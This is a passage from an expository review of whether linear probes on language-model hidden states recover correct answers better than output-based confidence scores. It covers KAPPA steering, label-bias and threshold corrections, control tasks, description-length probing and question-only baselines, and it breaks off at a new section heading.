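If a probe ranks answers well, one can sample many answers and keep the one it scores highest. Gekhman and colleagues tried this with their 1,000 samples. Averaged over the three models, the greedy answer was right for 21.2% of questions, the most frequent answer for 22.0%, the answer with the highest P(a|q) for 22.3%, and the probe's top-scored answer for 23.7%. The probe's gain over the greedy answer is only 2.5 percentage points (12% in relative terms), and the comparison leaves out P(True), the best of the output scores.

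A perfect judge of the same samples would have reached 44.3% accuracy, so the probe missed nearly half of the available right answers. When the dataset's answer was added to the candidates, the probe's accuracy rose to 32.0%. This increase shows how much the probe's results depend on which candidates the model generates, though adding the answer isn't a usable method because it requires already having it.

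Orgad and colleagues found larger gains with 30 samples per question. For the instruction-tuned Mistral 7B, using the probe to choose an answer gave 71% accuracy on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA, compared with 63% for the greedy answer and 67% for a majority vote. On arithmetic questions, the probe reached 70%, compared with 55% for the greedy answer and 57% for the majority vote. The probe did not improve the base version of Mistral on TriviaQA, where it scored 62%, compared with 63% for the greedy answer and 65% for the majority vote.

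The averages combine gains on some questions with losses on others. On trivia questions where the instruction-tuned Mistral usually gave the same wrong answer but produced the right one at least once, as with Blaenavon, the probe picked a right answer 53% of the time, compared with 15% for picking one of the 30 samples at random. On questions the model usually got right, with occasional errors, the majority vote was right 99% of the time and the probe 89%. Someone labelling data this way would correct some persistent errors but introduce new ones. Orgad and colleagues present the probe as a diagnostic tool, not as a way to correct a model's mistakes.

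### When the options are on the page

A multiple-choice question includes the right answer among its options, so a model cannot fail by never generating it. In *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, Park, Pyun and Jo (2026; first posted in 2025) used this setting to look for a gap between the answers a model encodes and those it gives. They trained two linear probes on the same hidden states, taken just before the model chose an option. The knowledge probe learned to predict the correct option, and the prediction probe learned to predict the model's choice. The prediction probe was often more than 90% accurate.

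Models often favour a particular answer letter or position, which could make a probe look good by comparison. To limit this, Park and colleagues tried 32 prompt formats, kept the one that produced the most balanced choices, and presented each question's options in several orders. For most of their benchmarks, the table shows each model's accuracy in per cent and the knowledge probe's gain over it in percentage points.

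| Benchmark | Content | Qwen2.5 7B | Probe's gain | Llama 3.1 8B | Probe's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | common misconceptions | 58.8 | +21.3 | 56.7 | +19.6 |
| BBQ-Age | stereotypes about age | 83.2 | +9.3 | 59.9 | +29.3 |
| BBQ-Religion | stereotypes about religion | 79.6 | +0.7 | 67.6 | +10.6 |
| BBH-Algorithmic | logic puzzles | 51.0 | +4.4 | 45.1 | +5.5 |
| GSM8K | arithmetic word problems | 47.8 | +2.5 | 32.6 | +4.1 |
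| MMLU Humanities | exam questions | 59.9 | +2.6 | 58.6 | +3.4 |
| MMLU STEM | exam questions | 65.2 | +0.2 | 54.7 | +0.2 |
| ARC-Challenge | school science | 90.9 | 0.0 | 85.0 | +0.2 |

The probe gained about 20 points over the models on TruthfulQA and almost nothing on MMLU STEM or ARC-Challenge. It stayed within 0.6 points of the models on the medical benchmark PubMedQA and the social science part of MMLU. Llama got 45% of the MMLU STEM questions wrong, and a linear probe did no better, so for most of these errors the hidden state does not contain the right answer in an easily readable form.

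Park and colleagues suggest that on questions about truthfulness and bias, a preference for giving a definite answer overrides the information in the hidden states. Roughly half the questions in BBQ lack the information needed to answer them, so the correct option is "undetermined". Llama chose that option in 13% to 27% of cases, whereas the knowledge probes chose it in 38% to 51%. The probes could have learned from the labels alone how often "undetermined" is correct, which nobody told the model. But they must have learned more than that, because the probes for Llama reached accuracies of 78% and 89%, and always choosing "undetermined" would give about 50%.

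Park and colleagues suggest that, on reasoning tasks, models trained to write out intermediate steps may not make full use of their hidden states when they have to answer at once. On GSM8K, a probe seems to recover very little of what those steps achieve. Qwen chose the right option for 47.8% of the problems and the probe for 50.3%, but Qwen got 91.6% right when it could respond freely, without options.

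*The Detection-Extraction Gap* (2026) found a similar effect with a larger reasoning model, Qwen3-32B. When forced to answer after the first 10% of its reasoning, the model gave the right answer on only 34% of problems, but it could reliably reach the right answer on 70% if allowed to continue. The paper presents this as evidence that information about the answer emerges well before the model can state it. But the model keeps computing as it writes, so its later success doesn't show that the answer was already encoded at the 10% mark.

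The difference in format could explain much of why the gaps are small on MMLU and ARC but large for the facts that Gekhman and colleagues tested. Choosing from a printed list is more like the check behind P(True) than like producing a name from scratch, and P(True) already closed a large part of the gap for Llama. The facts also differ from the benchmark questions in difficulty, since the greedy answers to the questions about spouses, manufacturers, labels and authors were right only about a fifth of the time.

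The gap between the probe's accuracy and the model's is smaller in larger models, at least on TruthfulQA. Among the Qwen3 models, it was 22.2 points at 4 billion parameters, 14.2 at 14 billion and 9.6 at 32 billion. The gap narrowed because the models' accuracy rose by 23 points from the smallest to the largest, while the probe's rose by only about 10. Park and colleagues speculate that small models may acquire knowledge through distillation from larger ones without becoming able to use it reliably. They add that distillation can't fully explain the gaps, because Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, which they class as non-distilled, had gaps of 28.8 and 19.6 points.

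Some reports of large gaps compare different metrics. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) studied medical cases written by physicians. A probe on Qwen2.5 7B distinguished hazardous cases from harmless ones with an AUC of 0.982, while the model's written output flagged 45.1% of the hazards. The paper describes this as a 53-point gap, but AUC measures how well cases are ranked, and a model that ranked every case perfectly could still flag only 45% of hazards if its threshold for flagging was too high.

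*Structured but Silent* (2026) tested ways to classify which capabilities a user's request calls for. A probe on Llama 3.1 8B reached 94.0%, while prompting the model with four examples reached 68.0%. A classifier that saw only which words occurred in the request reached 83.3%, so training on labels closed more than half of that gap without using the model.

### The angle between two probes

Park and colleagues also asked how a hidden state can encode both the right answer and a different choice. They subtracted the average of each probe's four weight vectors from each vector, since shifting every option's score by the same amount doesn't change which option scores highest. The resulting vectors span a subspace of at most three dimensions. They then measured the principal angles between the knowledge probe's subspace and the prediction probe's. An angle of 0° means the two subspaces share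 a direction, and 90° means a direction in one is perpendicular to the other.

On the three benchmarks where the model and the knowledge probe disagreed most, the mean angle was 60° to 80° in the middle layers and rose to nearly 90° in the late layers. Random subspaces of the same size have a mean angle of about 88.7°, because random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are usually almost perpendicular. Park and colleagues conclude that the model routes the correct answer and its own choice along separate directions, and that this misalignment underlies many of its errors.

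Two probes with perpendicular weights can still give the same output. For example, if every hidden state has the form (t, t), probes with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) both output t. Actual hidden states have correlations of this kind too. Park and colleagues projected the states onto the two subspaces and compared the results using centred kernel alignment, a similarity measure that runs from 0 to 1. The similarity was 0.4 to 0.8 at the layers where they later intervened, compared with at most about 0.2 for random subspaces.

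A second piece of evidence that the angle matters is that, across eight benchmarks, those with wider angles also had more disagreement between the probe and the model. The rank correlation was 0.976 for Llama, meaning the two orderings differ by one swap of neighbours, and 0.619 for Qwen, which was not statistically significant. Some correlation could arise from how the probes learn. Llama gets 85% of ARC-Challenge right, so the correct options and the model's choices are mostly the same labels, and two probes trained on similar labels should end up with similar weights.

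### Writing the probe's answer into the model

KAPPA, the intervention that Park and colleagues designed, edits the hidden state while the model is running. Let s_know and s_pred be the logits that the knowledge and prediction probes compute from a state h, and let the columns of W be the prediction probe's weight vectors. The smallest change to h that makes the prediction probe output the knowledge probe's logits is

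h′ = h + W(WᵀW)⁻¹(s_know − s_pred)

If the prediction probe has a single weight vector w and no offset, the edit adds w multiplied by (s_know − s_pred)/|w|² to the hidden state h. For example, if h is (1, 5), w is (2, 0) and s_know is 6, then s_pred is 2 and the multiplier is (6 − 2)/4 = 1. The edited state h′ is therefore (3, 5), and the prediction probe now outputs 6. The second coordinate doesn't change because w is zero there. In the main experiments, Park and colleagues strengthened the effect by multiplying s_know by 30 when they edited one layer and by 10 when they edited three or six.

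Editing six layers with KAPPA raised Llama's accuracy on TruthfulQA from 56.7% to 73.5%, close to the knowledge probe's 76.3%. Accuracy rose from 59.9% to 76.8% on BBQ-Age, and from 32.6% to 36.6% on GSM8K, where it matched the probe. Contrastive activation addition, an earlier method that adds a fixed vector to the hidden state, raised Llama's accuracy on TruthfulQA to only 62.3%. KAPPA improved Qwen much less. Qwen's accuracy on TruthfulQA rose from 58.8% to 64.1%, although its knowledge probe reached 80.1%.

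The edits had a small effect outside multiple choice. When Qwen answered TruthfulQA questions in its own words, KAPPA raised its accuracy from 41.7% to 44.2%, using probes trained only on the multiple-choice version. On GSM8K, accuracy fell from 91.6% to 90.7%.

These experiments are good evidence that the prediction probe's directions affect the model's choice, since changing the hidden state along them changes the answer. They are weaker evidence that the model could act on the right answer by itself. KAPPA computes the knowledge probe's answer outside the model's normal processing and then writes it into the hidden state, so it would improve accuracy even if the probe, not the model, had computed the answer. KAPPA can also pass on the probe's mistakes. On GSM8K, where Qwen3 14B was right 63.5% of the time and its knowledge probe 56.6%, single-layer KAPPA reduced the model's accuracy to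 53.0%.

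## How much of the gap remains when the output is read well?

Many studies that find a gap compare a probe trained on hundreds or thousands of labelled examples with an untrained reading of the output, so they mix the benefit of hidden states with the benefit of labels. For example, *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) trained probes to flag invented entities in long answers. Its linear probes reached AUCs above 0.85, while baselines that measured the model's uncertainty from its output stayed at or below 0.76. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) also compared trained probes with token entropy and perplexity, two measures of the model's uncertainty about the next token.

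Fine-tuning a model as a judge can work better than training a probe on its hidden states. *SIRIN* (2026), which presents a toolkit for detecting answers that their source texts do not support, reports that Qwen3-4B had an AUC of 0.761 as an untrained judge of question-answering responses. Probes on its hidden states reached 0.869 to 0.880, and the same judge reached 0.935 after fine-tuning on labelled examples. Fine-tuning also changes the hidden states, so the last result doesn't show what the original output contained. But anyone with enough labels to train a probe could consider fine-tuning the model instead.

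The untrained readings also have well-known faults, some of which can be corrected without any labels.

### Known faults in output readings

One fault is label bias, a preference for certain answers whatever the input. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) gave GPT-3 a prompt with one negative and one positive film review, followed by a third text to classify. When the third text was "N/A", the model gave "Positive" a probability of 61.8%. Their correction divides each label's probability by the probability that label receives when the input has no content. Suppose a real review gets 0.60 for "Positive" and 0.40 for "Negative". The corrected scores are 0.60/0.618 = 0.97 and 0.40/0.382 = 1.05, so the answer becomes "Negative". With two labels, this raises the threshold for "Positive" from 0.5 to 0.618.

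The bias depends heavily on the prompt. Reordering the same four examples changed the accuracy of a small GPT-3 model from 54.3% to 93.4%. For one sentiment prompt, the best threshold was 0.68, which gave 94% accuracy. Later variants of the correction replace "N/A" with random words from the task's texts, according to the survey *Calibration in Deep Learning* (2023).

Another fault arises when several wordings of an answer compete for probability. In *Surface Form Competition*, Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) give the example of a question about what a human should use to submerge himself in water, with the options "coffee cup", "whirlpool bath", "cup" and "puddle". A language model also gives probability to strings not on the list, such as "bathtub", which leaves less for the rare phrase "whirlpool bath". To correct for this, they divide each option's probability after the question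 by its probability after a neutral lead-in such as "the answer is". With the largest GPT-3, this raised accuracy from 61.0% to 66.7% on CommonsenseQA and from 33.2% to 58.0% on OpenBookQA, but lowered it from 57.6% to 53.5% on HellaSwag.

*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) points out that competition from unlisted strings can't change the answer if their total probability is smaller than the gap between the top two options. The competition should therefore matter little when a model reliably answers with a listed letter, and more when a score depends on the exact name of a company or person.

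A model's choice of letter can also reflect a preference for the letter itself. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, took 1,000 exam questions with 250 correct answers under each letter. Llama-30B chose A 34.6% of the time and D 15.8%. On the full exam, moving every correct answer to A raised its accuracy from 53.1% to 68.2%, and moving them all to D lowered it to 41.2%. The bias mostly shrank when the options had no letters, so a preference for particular letter tokens is a main cause. Zheng and colleagues correct the bias by reordering the options on a small share of the questions to estimate the model's preference for each letter, then removing that preference from the other predictions. The direction of the bias varies, and *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) found that some newer models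 avoid D.

### Repairing a model that always answers YES

Villuri and colleagues measured how much of a probe's advantage disappears after a correction of this kind. Their logic task has 30 structures, each written out for 20 topics, which gives 600 sets of premises. Each set has one conclusion that follows and one that doesn't. The invalid conclusion differs from the valid one by a single change in meaning, which in 527 cases reverses a statement's polarity. The labels are therefore exact, and the model has to answer only YES or NO. Holding out one structure at a time leaves 1,160 trials for training the probe.

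The table shows the results for three sizes of Qwen3. In the free-form condition, the model writes its own response. In the forced-choice condition, it must pick whichever of YES and NO is more likely.

| Measure | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-form accuracy | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Forced-choice accuracy | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Accuracy with a fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
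| AUC of the answer margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Probe's lead in AUC (before rounding) | 0.076 | 0.010 | 0.008 |

The smallest model answered YES every time because all 1,200 of its margins were positive, with an average 4.6 standard deviations above zero. Villuri and colleagues replaced the threshold of zero with a single number fitted on 29 structures and applied it to the thirtieth. Accuracy rose from 50.0% to 81.0%. Using the median margin as the threshold gave the same 81.0% without any labels, but it relies on knowing that half of the conclusions are valid, and someone labelling new data may not know what proportion are.

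The correction with empty inputs reached only 55.9% accuracy here, and its estimate of the offset moved by two standard deviations depending on the placeholder. A fitted threshold worked on new logical structures, but it has to be refitted for each prompt, because accuracy fell to 63–75% on rephrased prompts whose offsets differed by two standard deviations.

The probe on the smallest model was right on 89.8% of the trials. The new threshold closed 31 of the roughly 40 percentage points between the model's answers and the probe, leaving about 9. At 4B, the probe's accuracy was 95.0%, compared with 93.2% for the model's own answers. The probe was right on 52 (63.4%) of the 82 trials that this model got wrong. The totals imply that it was also wrong on about 30 trials that the model got right.

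By 8B, the probe's lead in AUC is barely distinguishable from zero, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.0001 to 0.019. Free-form accuracy is lower at this size because the model wrote neither YES nor NO in 113 of the 1,200 responses; on the rest, it was 93.7% accurate. Reading the margin avoids this problem too.

### Wrong threshold, wrong direction, or nothing there

If a model's answers are no better than guessing, comparing the margin with a probe can help to explain why. Villuri and colleagues distinguish three cases:

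- **Wrong threshold.** The margin has a high AUC, but nearly all margins fall on one side of zero. One fitted number can repair the answers.
- **Wrong direction.** The probe has a high AUC and the margin's is close to 0.5. The hidden states contain the verdict, but the vector that produces the margin misses it, so moving the threshold is useless.
- **Nothing there.** Both AUCs are low. A linear probe finds no verdict that the margin lacks, so probe labels would be no better.

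For the second case they recommend access to the model's internals, though in principle the probabilities of other tokens could also supply the missing verdict. The third diagnosis depends on how powerful the probe is, because a more powerful one might find a signal that a linear probe can't.

The threshold accounts for most of the failure on the logic task. Villuri and colleagues tested five models with different phrasings, meaningful answer words and option orders, for 90 combinations in total. Accuracy fell steadily as the average margin moved away from zero in either direction (rank correlation −0.93) and was at chance beyond about two standard deviations. The margin's AUC varied much less. The margin's direction was imperfect in the smallest model, where it separated valid from invalid conclusions 75% as well as the probe's direction did. At 4B parameters, the two were equally good.

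The output looks worse on their second task. An ant starts at the origin of a grid and makes a series of moves, such as three units left and two up, and the model judges whether a statement of the ant's final position is true. Every false position is the true endpoint of another path with the same number of moves, so the statement alone doesn't reveal whether it is true. A probe given only the statement had an AUC of exactly 0.500.

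On paths of four to six moves, Qwen3-0.6B's margin had an AUC of 0.538 and the probe reached 0.581, which Villuri and colleagues classify as no signal. On paths of two or three moves, the margin reached 0.587 and the probe 0.704. That lead of 0.118 is larger than the 0.076 on the logic task and makes up more than half of the probe's advantage over chance. So the wrong-direction problem was the larger one on the task with the fewest surface clues, at least in this very small model. With the 1.7B model, the margin's AUC was 0.799, and a new threshold raised accuracy from 52.5% to 70.9%.

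### Worked examples, reasoning and arbitrary symbols

For Qwen3-0.6B on the logic task, adding four solved examples to the prompt mostly had the same effect as changing the threshold. The average margin moved from 4.64 standard deviations above zero to 0.01, and accuracy rose to 81.4%. The margin's AUC barely changed, from 0.880 to 0.893, and the ranking of trials stayed similar, with a rank correlation of 0.79.

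Reasoning helped more. When the model could write up to 2,048 tokens before answering, it was right 90.2% of the time, about the same as the probe's 89.8% and well above the 81% achievable with the margin. A new threshold can't explain this improvement. The model probably did further computation as it wrote, though Villuri and colleagues do not establish the mechanism. Someone who needs labels can therefore either pay for many more tokens or collect gold labels to train a probe.

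Using arbitrary symbols as answers caused a failure that no threshold can fix. Villuri and colleagues told the models to answer "B" if the conclusion followed and "A" if it didn't. With one order of the options, the 4B model's margin had an AUC of 0.03, so it ranked almost every invalid conclusion above almost every valid one. Accuracy stayed at about 50% even with a fitted threshold. Reversing the sign of the margin would raise the AUC to 0.97, and a handful of gold labels would be enough to show that the sign is wrong. A probe learns the correct sign from its labels, but an untrained reading of the output can't detect the error.

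### Clues in the wording

A probe can also gain an advantage from clues that are visible in the text. On the logic task, Villuri and colleagues removed the premises and trained a probe on the model's states for the conclusion alone. This probe reached an AUC of 0.817, compared with 0.962 for a probe on the full prompt, even though nobody can tell whether a conclusion follows without seeing the premises. One reason may be that negated sentences sound less plausible, and on negations generated by rule the conclusion-only probe reached 0.933. On false conclusions that kept the same words but swapped the roles of two things, it reached only 0.592, while the full probe reached 0.915. The full probe therefore does depend on the premises, but its overall AUC overstates how much logic it detects.

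The clues are harder to remove when models write their own answers. Villuri and colleagues asked models to write conclusions, then compared probes with a classifier that used ten visible features of each answer, including its length, format and completeness. Two stronger language models judged which answers were correct. For the 4B model, the visible-feature classifier had an AUC of 0.947 on new data under the strict standard, compared with 0.818 for the hidden-state probe. Adding hidden states to the visible features did not improve the result. These models often failed by writing fragments or half of a conclusion, so a reader could tell from the form of such an answer that it was wrong.

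Labels based on keyword overlap made the probes look better than they were. When Villuri and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it shared enough keywords with the reference, the probe reached 0.856 and the visible features 0.870. Keyword overlap depends partly on wording, so anything that correlates with wording will predict it. The judges accepted 5.5% of the answers under the strict standard, whereas 15.7% passed the keyword rule. Before the model had written anything, four measures of the problem's difficulty, such as the number of premises, also beat every probe on new data.

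The hidden states may still contain information about written answers, but a probe's high AUC on such answers is weak evidence of information beyond the visible text unless a classifier trained on that text does worse. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found a similar problem in hallucination detection more generally. Hallucinated responses tended to be longer, and response length alone often matched or beat more sophisticated detection methods.

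### Training a reader on the output

If a probe is allowed to learn from labels, a classifier that reads the output should be too. In *Learning on LLM Output Signatures for Gray-Box Behavior Analysis*, Bar-Shalom, Frasca and colleagues (2025) argue that simple confidence scores ignore most of the information in the output. When the chosen token has probability 0.5, the rest may belong to one other token or be split among fifty tokens at 0.01 each, and a score based only on the chosen token treats these cases alike. Their classifier, LOS-Net, reads the largest probabilities and the chosen token's probability at every position of the response.

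In *Gray-Box Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Token Identities*, Goldshtein, Grunbaum and colleagues (2026) train a classifier on both the token probabilities and the identities of the ten likeliest tokens at each position. Identities can matter because the same probabilities can reflect uncertainty about the facts, as when they are split between "big" and "small", or only a choice of wording, as with "big" and "huge". Across three open models and three sets of questions, the average AUC was about 0.60 for the best simple confidence score, 0.72 for LOS-Net and 0.79 for their classifier. Training a classifier on the output therefore gained about 0.19 over the best simple score without access to hidden states. The labels were rough, since the researchers counted a response as correct if it contained the reference answer anywhere. They also did not test a hidden-state probe, so the results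 don't show how much of a probe's lead such a classifier would close.

Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) directly compared hidden states with logits in *What do your logits know?*, using models that take images as input. They showed Qwen3-VL-8B pictures of simple objects and asked whether a certain object was present. Linear probes then predicted other facts about the picture, using the same labels for every source. For the target's colour, which was one of eight, accuracy was 0.85 from the best layer's hidden states, 0.84 from the logits of 30 to 40 tokens, and 0.14 from the logits of "yes" and "no", close to the 0.12 expected from guessing.

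So nearly all of this apparent gap came from reading only two tokens. Some facts, such as the number of other objects, were harder to recover. Estimates of that number were off by 0.60 on average with hidden states, 0.84 with the largest set of logits (15 times the number of layers), and 1.78 with only "yes" and "no". Many commercial services reveal at most the top 20 logits, and under that limit accuracy on colour was no higher than 0.48. These facts were mostly irrelevant to the question, so the results show what information the logits can carry but don't directly show how well the logits identify right answers.

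### What a fair comparison holds equal

When comparing a probe with an output reader, the most important thing is to give both the same labels. If the probe learns from 2,000 gold labels, the output reader should get the same 2,000 and be free to use them to fit a threshold, choose a prompt, combine several scores or weight the logits of many tokens. *Uncertainty Estimation and Quantification for LLMs* (2024) sets up the problem this way, using hidden activations and output entropies as alternative features in one supervised task. When no labels are available, the output reader should at least apply the corrections that don't require them.

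The probe and the output reader also need to be scored on the same held-out questions with the same measure. Even then, comparing accuracies is misleading if only one of them has a fitted threshold. The comparison should include a classifier that sees only the text and is trained on the same labels, and another that sees only the candidate answer. Researchers should also report how many logits the output reader had and whether the model could reason before answering.

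By this standard, even Villuri and colleagues' comparison favours the probe, because the probe had over a thousand labels and the margin had none. Training a reader on many logits might have further reduced the probe's lead of 0.076. However, their tasks are synthetic and in English, and their largest model has only 8 billion parameters, so the finding that a threshold explains most of the gap may not hold for ordinary questions.

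Factual recall is the clearest case of a gap that a better threshold cannot close, since the probe that Gekhman and colleagues trained beat P(True) at ranking answers to the same question, and a threshold cannot change a ranking. But the probe was trained on 2,000 labelled questions, while P(True) used no labels. The probe's performance was very similar with 1,000 questions. No one has yet compared it with a classifier that is trained on the same questions and combines P(True), the probability of the answer and the logits of other tokens. Until someone does, the average gap of 40% in that study is best read as the advantage of a trained probe over untrained output scores.

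## Is the probe reading the model or learning the task itself?

A probe's right answer may come from the model's computation or from the probe's own training. Suppose a probe is trained to separate favourable film reviews from hostile ones. The hidden state encodes which words a review contains, so with enough labels the probe could learn that "dull" indicates a hostile review, whether or not the model had computed the review's sentiment. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) notes that a sufficiently expressive probe can learn any task this way if the representation preserves the input. Today's language models meet that condition, since ordinary prompts almost always get distinct hidden states.

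### Random labels

Hewitt and Liang measured how much a probe can learn by itself by giving it a task that the model cannot have learned. They used ELMo, a language model from 2018, and part-of-speech tagging, which assigns each word one of 45 tags such as noun or verb. For the control task, they drew a random tag for every word in the vocabulary and used it wherever the word occurred, so "cat" might be tagged as an adverb in every sentence. Knowledge of English doesn't help with random tags, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

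| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| The same, with dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| Hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The linear probe memorised many of the random tags, and the large probe memorised far more, though it was barely more accurate on real tags. The large probe's 97.3% accuracy is therefore weaker evidence about how ELMo represents grammar. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not help, but shrinking the large probe's hidden layer to ten units raised selectivity with almost no loss of accuracy.

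Selectivity also depends on the representation. The linear probe was 0.6 points less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first, but 5.4 points more selective, perhaps because the first layer makes it easier to identify the word. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that only the probe can learn random labels. Its prompt-based method scored 74.5% on a control task. That score would make it the least selective probe, but the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite.

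*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still presents control tasks as a standard baseline, but many researchers now just shuffle the labels, which is a weaker test. In Hewitt and Liang's control tasks, words from the training data appeared again in the test data, so a probe could score well by memorising their labels. A benchmark question usually appears only once. If its label is random, no classifier, however large, can predict it better than chance, so a low score does not show that the probe lacks the capacity to learn the real task. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), for example, probes trained on shuffled labels for a two-way task scored between 49.8% and 50.2%, while those trained on the real labels reached almost 100%. This check rules out some experimental errors, such as test labels leaking into training, but a classifier trained on the text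 alone could also pass it.

A more informative control keeps some structure that the probe might exploit. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether copying a hidden state from a model's written reasoning into another run will succeed. Copying succeeds more often for states from early in the reasoning, so a probe could score well by detecting only position. One control shuffles the labels among states at the same position. The real probes beat this control by an average of 0.284 AUC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen2.5 7B, so they detect more than position. For factual questions, a similar control could shuffle labels within each topic.

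Another approach is to make the probe so small that it can hardly learn a complicated task itself. In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) compressed hidden states until a linear probe had fewer than 80 parameters, and it still detected concepts such as ambition with good accuracy. A probe that small can still learn a simple cue in the wording. To limit such cues, the researchers generated each pair of texts, one with the concept and one without, from the same template sentence.

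### Counting the effort

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how hard it is for a probe to become accurate. They imagine that Alice and Bob both have the hidden states, but only Alice has the labels. She wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If a probe gives the correct label probability p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits, so better predictions make the message shorter. Bob also needs the probe, and a complicated probe takes more bits to describe.

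Their online code avoids sending the probe. Alice sends the first block of labels without any predictions. Both then train the same probe on that block and use it to encode the next one, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue. The total length is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1)

where t₁ is the number of labels in the first block, K is the number of possible labels, and pᵢ is the probability assigned by a probe trained on the first i blocks.

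Suppose there are 1,000 yes-or-no labels in blocks of 100, 300 and 600. Encoding the first block takes 100 bits. With one model's hidden states, the probe gives each correct label a probability of 0.9 in the second block and 0.95 in the third, which adds 46 and 44 bits for a total of 190. With another model's hidden states, the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.95, which adds 221 and 44 bits for a total of 365. The probes end up equally good, but the second total is higher because the second probe needed more labels to get there.

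Voita and Titov tested this on ELMo's lowest layer, which represents each word without its context. A probe with two hidden layers predicted 93.7% of the real tags correctly and 96.3% of the random ones, so its selectivity was negative. But sending the real tags took only 173 kilobits, compared with 302 for the random ones. Of the ten probe designs tested on this layer, eight were more accurate on the random tags, but all ten produced a shorter code for the real tags.

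They also used a code whose length directly counts the probe's weights, so that training removes units the probe doesn't need. On the next layer, the probe's two hidden layers shrank from 1,000 units each to 55 and 35 for the real tags, and to 272 and 260 for the random ones. For someone who wants training labels, a short online code means that a probe needs few gold labels to become accurate.

### The case for the best probe

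Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the idea that probes should be simple. If the question is how much information a representation contains about a label, any probe gives a lower bound:

I(label; state) ≥ H(label) − the probe's cross-entropy

Here H(label) is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the state. A probe with lower cross-entropy gives a tighter bound, so one should use the best probe available, however complex. Pimentel and colleagues see a "false dichotomy" between a representation that encodes a property and a probe that has learned the task. They also object that control tasks penalise memorisation, which is part of knowing a language. The ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table that guesses the most common tag for unfamiliar words.

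They argue that the hidden states for a whole sentence contain the same information as the sentence, so a perfect probe would reveal facts about language and nothing specific to the model. They therefore measured how much a model adds to a simpler source, comparing multilingual BERT, whose states depend on context, with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector. For part-of-speech tags, BERT gave a higher estimate in only five of 11 languages, and its advantage in English was 0.16 bits out of 3.61. For grammatical relations between words, it did better in all 11, but by at most about 12%.

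In Turkish, BERT's estimated advantage on tags was −0.13 bits, although its states must contain at least as much information as the word alone. Trained on finite data, the probe failed to extract that information. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should study how easy information is to extract, which description length and Xu and colleagues' usable information are meant to measure. For producing labels, Pimentel and colleagues' advice to use the best probe is sound, and so is their comparison with a simpler source, which shows what the model contributes.

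### Predictions from the question alone

Comparing a probe with a classifier that has no access to the model can make the probe's results look less impressive. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, studied probes that predict, before Llama 3 8B answers a factual question, whether it will be right. They gave the same task to such a classifier, built on sBERT, a text encoder with 22.7 million parameters that turns the question into a vector. This classifier can still use the question's topic, since a model that is good at science and bad at history will fail more often on history questions. It can also use the format, because a question with two options is easier to guess.

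The table shows the AUCs on two datasets, before and after Seo and colleagues removed one such shortcut. The AUCs in the last column are based only on Llama's output probabilities after an instruction to answer in one word.

| Questions | Text encoder | Probe on Llama | One-word confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | 0.826 | 0.888 | 0.692 |
| ParaRel, tested on new topics | 0.576 | 0.703 | 0.731 |
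| HotpotQA | 0.684 | 0.806 | 0.777 |
| HotpotQA, no two-option questions | 0.554 | 0.732 | 0.738 |

On the original ParaRel, the text encoder's AUC was 0.062 below the probe's. On new topics, both did much worse, but the probe's lead roughly doubled to 0.127. So the probe detects something about Llama, though much of its original score came from the questions. Without the shortcuts, the output confidence did slightly better than the probe. Seo and colleagues treat the probe's lead as the model's own contribution, which is only approximate because AUCs do not add up this way.

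A probe can also beat a text encoder because the probed model represents the text better. In *Knowing Before Saying*, Afzal, Matthes and colleagues (2025) used a probe to predict whether Llama 3.1 8B would solve a mathematics problem, before the model began its answer. On three balanced datasets, the probe's accuracy was 60.0%, 76.4% and 69.1%, compared with 53.5%, 69.1% and 66.2% for a classifier on BERT. They interpret the difference as evidence that Llama's states encode intermediate calculations. But Llama also processes mathematical text much better than BERT, so its states may simply represent the difficulty of a problem better.

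Probing a large model can have a considerable advantage over using a text classifier when wording is misleading. *Structured but Silent* probed for the capabilities a request calls for, and included 220 requests with misleading wording. One mentions that a report called "Current Stock" lists 44 USB-C cables, then asks how many cables are in the report. The title suggests that the model needs to look up live data, but the answer is in the question. Probes on four models classified 58% to 62% of these requests correctly, while three text classifiers, including one on a modern sentence encoder, managed 36% to 39%. On ordinary requests, the text classifiers came within about 12 points of the best probe.

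### Another model's hidden states

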